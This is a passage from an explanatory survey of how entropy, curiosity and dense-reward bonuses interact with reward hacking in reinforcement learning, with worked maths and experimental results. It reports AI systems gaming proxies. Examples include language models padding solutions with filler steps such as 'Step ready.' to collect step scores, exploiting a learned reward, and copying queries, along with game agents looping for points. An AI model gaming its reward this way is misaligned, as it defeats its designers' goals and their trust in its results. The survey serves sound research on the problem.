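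SAC and PPO differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of SAC that ignores the bonus wherever it greatly changes the estimated values of actions. This version mostly corrected the vehicle and quadrotor policies, which is better evidence that the bonus had caused the failures. The method isn't a practical remedy, because comparing the values with and without the bonus is unrealistic in large tasks.

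### What the bonus does for the optimizer

In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues tested why the bonus keeps training from settling too early. They used a five-by-five grid with a small reward in one corner and a larger one in another, and calculated the exact direction of improvement at each step so that sampling noise couldn't affect the result. About 25 percent of runs still ended at the smaller reward without an entropy bonus, compared with none when they used a bonus that shrank during training.

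Without the bonus, a policy that always went to the smaller reward was on a flat region of the objective, separated from the better solution by worse policies. The bonus added directions in which the policy could improve and leave the flat region. Ahmed and colleagues also found that the objectives in Hopper and Walker, two simulated walking tasks, were smoother when they directly made policies more random. The more random policies could be trained with larger steps and ended with two to eight times the reward.

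More randomness made little difference to the final reward in HalfCheetah, the robot that learned to slide on its back in Irpan's example. So entropy bonuses don't reliably remove even the failures they were meant to remove.

In the grid, the better behaviour already had the higher reward, and the entropy bonus helped the optimizer reach it. If the larger reward had been for a hack, the same bonus would have raised the share of runs that learned the hack from about 75 percent to 100 percent.

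### Entropy collapse in language models

Engineers now worry about entropy collapse in RLVR. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes this as a drop in entropy early in training that continues towards zero. In common methods such as GRPO, the updates that make the model's next word more predictable outweigh those that make it less predictable.

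Entropy loss compounds during training. As successful responses are reinforced, the model samples fewer alternatives and has less chance of finding anything better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

A simple bonus often fails to prevent this. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues showing that an entropy term with a fixed weight is not enough. Newer methods are more selective. *PAEC* adds entropy only at positions likely to affect the later reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and added a limited entropy term to the training signal.

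*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead uses negative entropy as the only reward, so training favours responses in which the model is confident. This probably helps when a model's confident answers tend to be right, so whether more or less entropy is useful depends on what the model already knows.

None of these methods checks whether the reward is right. Keeping entropy high keeps the model trying unusual responses, which could help it find a rare hack if the checker is faulty.

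### Protection against a worst-case reward

There is a serious theoretical case for using entropy against a wrong reward. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Eysenbach and Levine imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then replaces the proxy reward $r$ with another reward $\tilde r$. The opponent can choose any reward in the set

$$\tilde{\mathcal R}(\pi) = \left\{\tilde r : \mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t \log\int e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\,da\right] \le \epsilon\right\}.$$

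Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, the integral runs over all actions, and $\epsilon$ limits how far the opponent can lower the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a policy's worst-case return over this set equals its return plus its entropy, up to a constant. The policy that maximizes reward plus entropy therefore has the highest worst-case return against this opponent.

We can derive the result for one step and two actions. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the amounts by which the opponent lowers the two rewards. With a temperature $\tau$, and scaled so that leaving the reward unchanged costs nothing, the set becomes

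$$\tau\log\frac{e^{d_1/\tau}+e^{d_2/\tau}}{2} \le \epsilon.$$

The opponent wants to make the policy's average loss, $\pi_1d_1+\pi_2d_2$, as large as possible. Lowering action $a$'s reward a little more adds to the loss at rate $\pi_a$ and uses up the budget at rate $e^{d_a/\tau}/(e^{d_1/\tau}+e^{d_2/\tau})$. At the opponent's best choice these rates are equal for both actions, so

$$d_a = \tau\log\pi_a + \tau\log 2 + \epsilon.$$

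Subtracting the average loss from the average proxy reward gives the worst case:

$$\sum_a \pi_a r_a + \tau H(\pi) - \tau\log 2 - \epsilon.$$

The last two terms don't depend on the policy, so the same exponential policy as before gives the best guarantee, whatever the budget.

### Where a typical hack falls

In a typical hack, the proxy is roughly right about most behaviours but far too high for one. Suppose the proxy gives the hack a reward of 1.0 when its true reward is 0, and correctly gives the intended action 0.8. Then $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$. A large enough budget puts this true reward inside the set, but each unit of budget lowers the guarantee by one unit.

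| Temperature | Budget needed | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Always choosing the intended action would earn 0.8, and tossing a coin would earn 0.4. The theorem covers the hack, but the reward it guarantees is less than the 0.4 from tossing a coin.

The guarantee is weak because the set treats the two actions alike. Lowering only the intended action's reward by 1 uses as much of the budget as lowering only the hack's by 1. A policy that protects against both errors can't favor the intended action, for the same reason that generic fixes failed under the label swap earlier. Against the best policy, the opponent chooses a reward that makes the two actions equal, which removes the hack's lead but doesn't give the intended action one.

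Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the result to many other penalties. They also prove that the regularized policy is optimal for the worst-case reward, which sounds stronger than it is. For entropy, they show that this reward has the form

$$r^*(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')],$$

where $V$ assigns a value to each state and $s'$ is the next state. Under such a reward, any action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state adds up to $V(s)$. Every policy is therefore optimal for it, including one that always hacks. The useful part of the theorem is the guarantee.

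Husain and colleagues charge the opponent a price for changing the reward instead of setting a budget. In the two-action case, the price is

$$\tau\left(\frac{e^{d_1/\tau}+e^{d_2/\tau}}{2}-1\right).$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the opponent incurs a penalty of about 0.09 for lowering the hack's reward by 0.1, but about 1,100 for lowering it by 1. The opponent would never accept a penalty that large, so at low temperatures the result protects mainly against small errors. A reward model that is slightly wrong about many responses fits this assumption much better than a checker that gives full marks to a hack.

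### Experiments with disturbed tasks

Eysenbach and Levine tested their theorem on four simulated control tasks by scoring policies on the worst-case reward, $r - \log\pi$. Only the policies trained with the bonus did well. But the average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, so the test measured the same quantity that training maximized. It confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that the policies would do well under a reward someone actually wanted.

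Eysenbach and Levine's tests with physical disturbances are more informative. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole. When they moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the policy trained with entropy still succeeded. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. In a related pushing task, only the largest entropy weight they tried protected against larger disturbances. These results support using entropy when conditions change, but the goal of inserting the peg stayed the same.

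A different bonus rewards variety in the states a policy visits, instead of in its actions. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar theorem for it. If there are $S$ states and $d(s)$ is the average amount by which the opponent lowers the reward in state $s$, the set is

$$\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_s e^{d(s)/\tau}\right) \le \epsilon.$$

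At very low temperatures, the budget limits the largest reward reduction the opponent can make in any state. At very high temperatures, it limits only the average reduction over all states, so the opponent can concentrate the whole reduction in one state. Suppose a hack occurs in one of 100 states, and its true reward is 1 lower than its proxy reward. To allow a reduction that large in that state, the budget must be nearly 1 at very low temperatures but only 0.01 at very high ones.

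This set fits hacks better, since they are often large errors in a few states. But the same budget allows an equally large error in any other state. Guarding against all of these errors requires the policy to spread its visits widely, so it spends less time in the hack state and also less time where the designers want it.

Ashlag and colleagues trained agents to cross an empty grid to a goal in the far corner, then changed the grid:

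| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A large wall | State entropy helped most |
| Small scattered obstacles | Both bonuses helped, action entropy slightly more |
| A goal in a random place | Both bonuses helped, state entropy more |

(The agents with the state bonus also had some action entropy, to keep training stable.)

Moving the goal is a real change in the reward, and entropy helped because agents that explored more widely were more likely to find the new goal, and reaching it once counted as success. Occasional success usually isn't enough to fix a hack. If a coding model cheats on half its tasks, its honest work on the other half doesn't undo the damage.

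In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck around an obstacle, the state bonus could do worse than the action bonus when the agent estimated state entropy from only a few runs. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that either bonus can make a policy's worst outcomes arbitrarily worse, because neither favours safe, predictable paths.

### A test with a learned reward

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested an entropy bonus with an imperfect reward model. They trained three sizes of the open model Pythia to summarize posts, replacing the usual KL penalty with the entropy bonus. They divided the bonus by the response's length because longer responses can accumulate more entropy. The language model GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries.

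At the learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, every run with an entropy bonus soon over-optimized, meaning that it exploited the reward model at the expense of quality. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved steadily, but it did about as well with the entropy weight set to zero, so the lower learning rate had helped and the bonus had added little. The middle-sized model over-optimized at every entropy weight tested, even at a twentieth of the original rate.

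Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimized and fell in the stable ones. Çağatan and Akgün then reversed the sign of the entropy bonus, so that training penalized entropy. The smallest model no longer over-optimized at the original learning rate, which suggests that the bonus had contributed to the problem. The change didn't fix the middle-sized model.

The proposed explanation for the failure is that the bonus grows as a response becomes less likely, so it rewards a policy that already produces strange text for continuing, and nothing pulls the policy back towards ordinary summaries. Each setting was run only once, so the differences between model sizes may be partly due to chance, but the middle-sized model failed at all six entropy weights.

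### How entropy can help with a wrong reward

When an entropy bonus helps with a wrong reward, it mostly does so by weakening the optimization. Karwowski and colleagues varied the strength of optimization by changing the bonus's weight, and we can do the same for the cleaning robot whose proxy reward swaps the values of the kitchen and the attic. If the robot chooses a room with the exponential formula, its average true reward is 2.01 at a temperature of 0.2, 2.19 at 1 and 1.88 at 5. It would earn 2 by fully optimizing the proxy.

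At the best of these temperatures, the robot gains about 0.19 in true reward, while it would gain 1 by working only in the kitchen. Someone would have to measure the true reward to find that temperature. At every setting, the robot still spends more time in the attic than in the kitchen.

In the moved-goal experiment, entropy helped because it was correct to assume that the reward might be anywhere on the grid and that one visit was enough to collect it. The bonus can't anchor the policy to good behaviour, because it pulls towards choosing every action equally often, which for a language model means producing random text.

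## Curiosity and exploration bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for varying its actions, even if they all lead to the same place. A curiosity bonus depends on what the agent encounters, so random movement in a familiar corner earns little. In the notation of *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), the agent trains on

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

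where $e_t$ is the reward from the task (here the proxy reward), $i_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is its weight. The main designs differ in how they calculate $i_t$.

### Measuring novelty

A count-based bonus depends on $N(s)$, the number of times the agent has visited state $s$:

$$i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}.$$

The exploration bonus is 1 on the first visit to a state and falls to 0.1 by the hundredth. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this rate of decay as a near-optimal trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, as long as there are few enough states to count.

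In a video game, almost every screen is new in some detail, so most counts would never get past 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces them with pseudo-counts. A model estimates how probable each screen is, and training it once more on the same screen raises the estimate from $\rho$ to $\rho'$. The pseudo-count is about $\rho/(\rho'-\rho)$. If the estimate rises from 0.010 to 0.011, the screen counts as having appeared about ten times.

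Another design trains a network $f$ to predict what will happen next and pays the agent for the network's mistakes:

$$i_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ condenses a screen into a shorter list of numbers. The error is large where the agent has little experience, and also where the outcome is random, however much experience the agent has.

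Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoid random outcomes by changing what the network has to predict. They fix a network $g$ with random weights and train another network $\hat g$ to copy its output:

$$i = \lVert \hat g(x) - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

The same screen always produces the same output, so the error falls as $\hat g$ is trained on more screens like it. The method was tested on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart.

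| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 |
| PPO with a bonus for failing to predict the next screen | 400 |
| PPO with random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

Random network distillation corrected much of the optimization failure seen in the agent without a bonus, but the agent still rarely got past the first level. Passing that level requires saving two keys, which the agent could instead use on easier doors for immediate reward.

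### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that persist

Suppose a hack earns a proxy reward of 1.0 per attempt and the intended behaviour earns 0.8. The agent has already hacked many times, so the hack's bonus is close to zero. With a count-based bonus and $\beta = 1$, the first attempt at the intended behaviour earns 1.8, and the agent switches to it. But by the 25th attempt the bonus has dropped to 0.2, so the intended behaviour earns only 1.0, about the same as the hack. After that, the agent goes back to hacking.

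A bonus that fades therefore gets the agent to try the intended behaviour, but the proxy reward determines which behaviour the agent finally chooses. If the two rewards were swapped, the same 25 or so attempts would be enough for the agent to discover that the intended behaviour has the higher reward.

A bonus that doesn't fade becomes part of the objective, and occasionally this helps. Suppose the designers of Boat Race give a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ the $n$th time the boat enters a tile, and restart the counts with every episode. In 96 steps, a boat sailing laps enters each of the eight tiles 12 times and earns a total bonus of about 44.9. A boat going back and forth enters two tiles 48 times each and earns about 24.9. The proxy reward is the same for both, so the bonus makes laps the higher-scoring route, but only because the intended route happens to cover more of the track.

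Randomness can also keep a bonus from fading. An agent rewarded for failing to predict the next screen could collect the bonus forever by watching static on a television, so researchers call this the noisy TV problem. The problem arose on its own in Montezuma's Revenge, where the game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random. Near a doorway, the agent couldn't predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, which explains the score of 400.

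A programmer named Whidden had a similar problem with an agent trained to play Pokémon Red, as described in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Whidden rewarded the agent for any screen that didn't closely match one it had seen before. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and moving people, because their changing combinations kept counting as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent moved on to the rest of the map. Without knowing the aim of the game, Whidden would have had no reason to raise the threshold.

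Even the bonus from random network distillation can keep affecting behaviour for a long time. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists the disappearance of this bonus as a drawback, but how fast it declines depends on how the networks learn and is hard to predict. After Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

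*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that novelty bonuses can change which policy is best, even though they usually shrink as states become familiar. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prevent this for most such bonuses by adjusting the bonus so that its expected total from any point in an episode doesn't depend on the agent's next action. The adjusted bonus can still speed up learning, but the best policies under the proxy reward stay the same, even if they are reward hacks.

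### Learning from curiosity alone

A curiosity bonus contains no information about the designers' goal. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction errors in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that only tries to stay alive gets a high score.

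The better of the two main versions of the agent outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. Random play is a low bar, but in some games the agent scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict and so earns more bonus. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it learned to keep the ball in play. A similar agent got through 11 levels of Super Mario Bros.

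Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are responsible for this match. Designers keep players interested by putting new things further along the intended path, so an agent that looks for new things tends to make progress. The generic bonus relies on an assumption about the task that is correct because people deliberately designed the games that way.

Even in games, curiosity doesn't reliably match the goal. In some, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent could do worse than random play. When a curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew longer until they exceeded a limit of the game software, which began changing the background colours at random. Long rallies are interesting to predict, but the goal in Pong is to end them by winning the point.

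Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it. With a curiosity bonus added, they usually learned to reach it consistently. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

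### Paying for variety instead of information

Curiosity bonuses don't reliably help an agent learn what its options are. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) that several popular bonuses can favour a policy that learns less than it could. They analyse the policies that maximize each bonus, so the results don't depend on a weak optimizer.

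Their main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with a display. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off. If it plays, the display stays on, but the agent isn't told whether the alarm will ring. It can hear the alarm in either case. Pressing a button on the display chooses which of two digits appears, and a coin toss decides the digit's colour. The agent knows these rules from the start, so the display can't teach it anything.

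One count-based bonus gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ the $n$th time a symbol appears. In a run of 100 steps where the alarm stays silent, an agent that inspects then sees the same blank symbol almost every time and receives about 19 in total. If it instead plays and keeps pressing one button, about half of its observations are split between two colours of the same digit, and it receives about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes the expected bonus skips the inspection.

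A bonus for surprise gives the same result. The bonus is $-\log_2 q$ for an observation to which the agent gave probability $q$, so each coin toss gives one bit. In 100 steps, the agent receives about 50 bits from the display for colours that reveal nothing, but only one bit, once, for the answer about the alarm. Empowerment, a bonus for having influence over future observations, also favours the display because the agent can choose the digit.

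An information-gain bonus does better. It rewards changes in the agent's beliefs about which possible world it is in, and the coin tosses don't change those beliefs. Over any fixed number of steps, it favours inspection. Two other bonuses for belief changes fail in a different example, where they favour learning three facts one at a time over learning four such facts at once, because many small changes of belief can add up to a larger bonus than one big change.

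Viteri and colleagues also give conditions for success. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent initially gives each some probability, every real improvement in what a policy learns raises its total information gain over an unlimited run. With infinitely many worlds, this can fail. In the alarm example, an agent that plays will eventually hear any alarm that rings, so its expected total information gain equals that of an agent that inspects. Yet however long the silence has lasted, the agent that plays still can't rule out a later alarm.

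Even a bonus that makes the agent learn everything about its surroundings may not correct the proxy. An agent could learn how CoastRunners works, including where the finish line is, and then use that knowledge to circle the lagoon more efficiently. To correct the proxy, the agent has to gather evidence about what the designers want, as the house robot does when it asks someone whether showering is useful, and training has to use that evidence.

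### Wider search under a wrong reward

Exploration fixes a failure when the intended behaviour scores higher and the agent has never tried it, as in the nine-room maze. If a hack scores highest, exploration makes the agent more likely to find the hack. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance per episode of stumbling on some behaviour has about a 10 percent chance of finding it within 1,000 episodes. If a bonus makes the discovery ten times as likely in each episode, that chance rises to 63 percent. The increase is the same whether the behaviour is reaching the goal of the maze or overwriting the tests.

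A search for novelty can find behavior that researchers did not expect. In an example described by Dharna and colleagues, Batra and colleagues were looking for as many ways as possible for a robot to walk, classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that a value near zero was impossible. After they removed a rule that ended a run when the robot fell, it dropped to the ground and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. This was a success for researchers who wanted variety, but it would be a new hack for someone who wanted a walking robot and rewarded forward speed. Removing the rule also contributed, because the rule would have ended the run before the robot could move this way.

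Few experiments have directly tested how often curiosity reduces or worsens reward hacking. To do so, researchers would need to train agents with and without a bonus on a reward with a known hack, and track both the proxy and the true reward. In most studies of curiosity, researchers instead assume that the task reward is correct. Forbes and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was plenty of theoretical work on the risks of these bonuses but little empirical study.

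Recent work on language models hasn't filled the gap. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tests a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. It measures which problems the agent can solve but doesn't measure reward hacking. A memory conflict also stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, prompting the agent to explore delayed the unsafe path but didn't prevent it.

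In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report success with what they call forced exploration. They trained a language model to rewrite search queries to help a search system find better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. When they tried to reproduce earlier methods, models often learned to copy the query unchanged, which Wang and colleagues call reward hacking. They changed the prompt to encourage new wording and subtracted a fixed penalty $p$ whenever the output was identical to the input.

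| Training condition | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says to keep the query if no better one is found | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt encourages exploration, with a penalty of 0.02 for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Copying was mostly an optimization failure by the test used throughout this report. The original queries scored 0.663 on this set of questions, below the trained model's rewrites, so good rewriting already earned more reward than copying on average. The exploration prompt helped the model find good rewrites, though part of the improvement may have come from dropping the old instruction to keep the query.

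The penalty targets a specific unwanted behaviour, copying the query, so it isn't a generic fix. It is also imperfect, because for some queries copying is the right way to get the good results that users want. If copying a query scores 0.90 and the best rewrite scores 0.89, a penalty of 0.02 for copying favours the rewrite, which is the worse query. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for the slightly lower score in the last row, although a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance.

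### The danger of trying everything

Exploration can also do harm before it finds anything useful. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents designed to eventually do as well as possible in any environment that a computer could simulate. It proves that if no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has lost so much ability to act that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

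The proof rests on the agent's uncertainty about where reward might be. Suppose it has tried some plan ten times without success. There is a possible world that looks exactly the same so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh try. An agent that must do well in every possible world therefore has to try again. The same reasoning applies after each further failure, even if the plan is dangerous. If each try carries a 1 percent risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500.

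Hardly any practical system has to meet such a demanding standard, and an agent whose curiosity bonus fades can stop exploring. The theorem is better read as a reason not to assume that more exploration is always safer. Much of the evidence for curiosity comes from games, where an agent can restart after a fatal mistake. In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues counted the novelty an agent could expect after a game ended, partly so that the risk of dying wouldn't make it too cautious. A surgical robot's fatal mistake can't be undone. A wrong reward adds to the danger because it may not account for the damage that exploration does.

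Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it does whatever it estimates will earn the most reward. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that its reliance on the mentor shrinks towards zero.

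Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid where any cell might contain a trap that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves, all three of which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

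This caution takes up the mentor's time, and Mentee is no longer guaranteed to find behaviour better than the mentor's. Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on its own mistaken beliefs. The mentor's knowledge of the traps makes exploration safer but doesn't change the reward that Mentee maximizes.

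## Dense rewards and step-by-step feedback

A curiosity bonus encourages an agent to search until it finds a reward by chance. Dense rewards reduce the role of chance by giving the agent credit for progress along the way. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, and an untrained agent gets each one right half the time. With a sparse reward, given only at the end, the agent succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts and learns almost nothing from the rest.

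A failed attempt may contain nine good choices and one bad one, and a score of zero doesn't show which one was bad. Working out how much each decision contributed to the result is the credit assignment problem. Rewarding individual steps makes this easier and makes early progress easier to find, but the extra rewards can change which behaviour scores best.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that never changes which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, for instance a higher one for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

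$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount that applies to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that leaves a building in three moves might collect these bonuses:

| Move | Potential before and after | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk to corridor | 1, 2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Corridor to door | 2, 3 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Door to outside | 3, 0 | −3.0 | −2.43 |

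The discounted bonuses add up to −1, which is the negative of the potential at the desk. If the robot went back to its desk once before leaving, the total would still be −1.

The proof is the same sum for any path. Over $T$ steps, the potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

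If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, the total is the same as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the first term shrinks to zero. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs further assumptions about the task.

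The bonus can still speed up learning, because the robot earns 0.8 for its first good move without having to reach the exit. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for agents that keep a running estimate of the return from each action, the bonus has the same effect on learning as adding the potential to the initial estimates. A good potential is therefore a good first guess, which later experience can correct.

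### When the original reward is wrong

Like the adjusted curiosity bonuses of Forbes and colleagues, a potential-based bonus preserves the optimum even when it is wrong. Suppose circling the lagoon earns the CoastRunners boat 1,200 points and racing earns it 1,000. A designer who knows that the boat should finish could choose a potential that rises all the way to the finish line. If the potential at the start is 50, the bonus lowers both totals by 50, to 1,150 and 950, and circling still earns 200 more points than racing.

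A designer correcting the reward therefore has to use a bonus that can change which policy is optimal. In Boat Race, adding 1 for each clockwise step and subtracting 1 for each counter-clockwise step would break the tie between sailing laps and the loophole of going back and forth. Over 100 steps, laps would earn 150 and going back and forth would earn 50. No potential defined on the tiles could do this, because a lap ends on the tile where it began. The correction works because the designer knows the boat should sail clockwise and has written that into the reward.

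Step-by-step rewards based on partial knowledge of the task can make behaviour worse. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, it learned to ride in circles. If the reward is 1 per metre of approach, an agent riding in a circle 20 metres across, far from the goal, earns 20 on the half of each lap that approaches the goal and loses nothing on the other half. It can repeat this indefinitely.

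The reward for arriving had ranked the two rides correctly, so the bonus caused the error in the objective. Subtracting 1 for each metre the bicycle moves away from the goal would remove the net gain from circling. Without discounting, this change makes the bonus potential-based, with minus the distance to the goal as the potential. Ng and colleagues trace well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lack this form. Their remedy restores the original objective, which is sufficient for the bicycle.

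The same mistake can happen with a robot arm that has 100 steps to put a block on a shelf, where success earns 10 and ends the run. The designer knows the arm must hold the block, so they add 0.2 for every step in which the gripper holds it. An arm that holds the block for 20 steps and then shelves it earns 14, while one that holds it for all 100 steps earns 20, because the bonus reflects the need to hold the block but not the need to let go. Shelving the block after 20 steps scores higher only if the bonus is below 0.125 per step.

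### More feedback or new information

"Dense" rewards can provide the same information more often or add new information about how to do the task. One way to tell which is to check whether the step rewards could be computed from the original reward. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which outcome feedback gives only the total reward of an attempt, while process feedback gives the reward of each step. If the step rewards add up to the same total, process feedback helps with credit assignment but doesn't change the objective.

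In research on mathematical reasoning, an outcome reward model scores a solution by whether its final answer is likely to be right, while a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on grade-school problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a right answer rested on flawed reasoning. In one example, a model reached the right number of face masks after writing that there are two days in a day.

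| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Human-written solutions, then step scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In each row, a reward model also helped to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. A check on the final answer gives the same result for sound and flawed reasoning that reach the same number. Human-written solutions contain information about sound reasoning, and the model trained on them reasoned about equally well whether the later reward was sparse or dense. The estimates of flawed reasoning are noisy because human raters often disagreed.

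One result complicates this reading, because a model that never saw the human solutions reduced flawed reasoning to 5.5 percent when trained against an outcome reward model. Uesato and colleagues found that this reward model agreed with human labels of the steps more often than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. They suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They expect the effect to be weaker outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to highly rated results.

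For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of model-written solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from 100 candidates on 72.9 percent of 234 recent mathematics and science exam questions, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote. Step labels also did better in smaller experiments where both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions. Step labels and outcome labels give the same information about a correct solution, but for an incorrect one, step labels also show where the first mistake is.

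These results made process reward models look like a promising source of dense rewards. But Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to select among finished solutions and never trained a policy to raise its scores. Uesato and colleagues did train on step scores, but their method left little room for gaming. They picked the best of 96 candidates for each step separately and cut solutions off at 15 steps, so a model gained nothing by writing more steps.

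### Training on step scores

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists its stated reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and so is judging whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also wrote that scoring steps with a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a system for retraining that model. For R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, the company used rules that checked the answer and its format. It used a learned reward for helpfulness elsewhere, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy exploited this reward while getting worse at complex reasoning.

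In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The reward was 5 for a correct answer, plus a score of at most 1 for each step. The model learned to add short steps with no content, such as "Step ready.", and eventually steps that were a single word or an emoji. In one solution, these filler steps each scored between 0.12 and 0.20.

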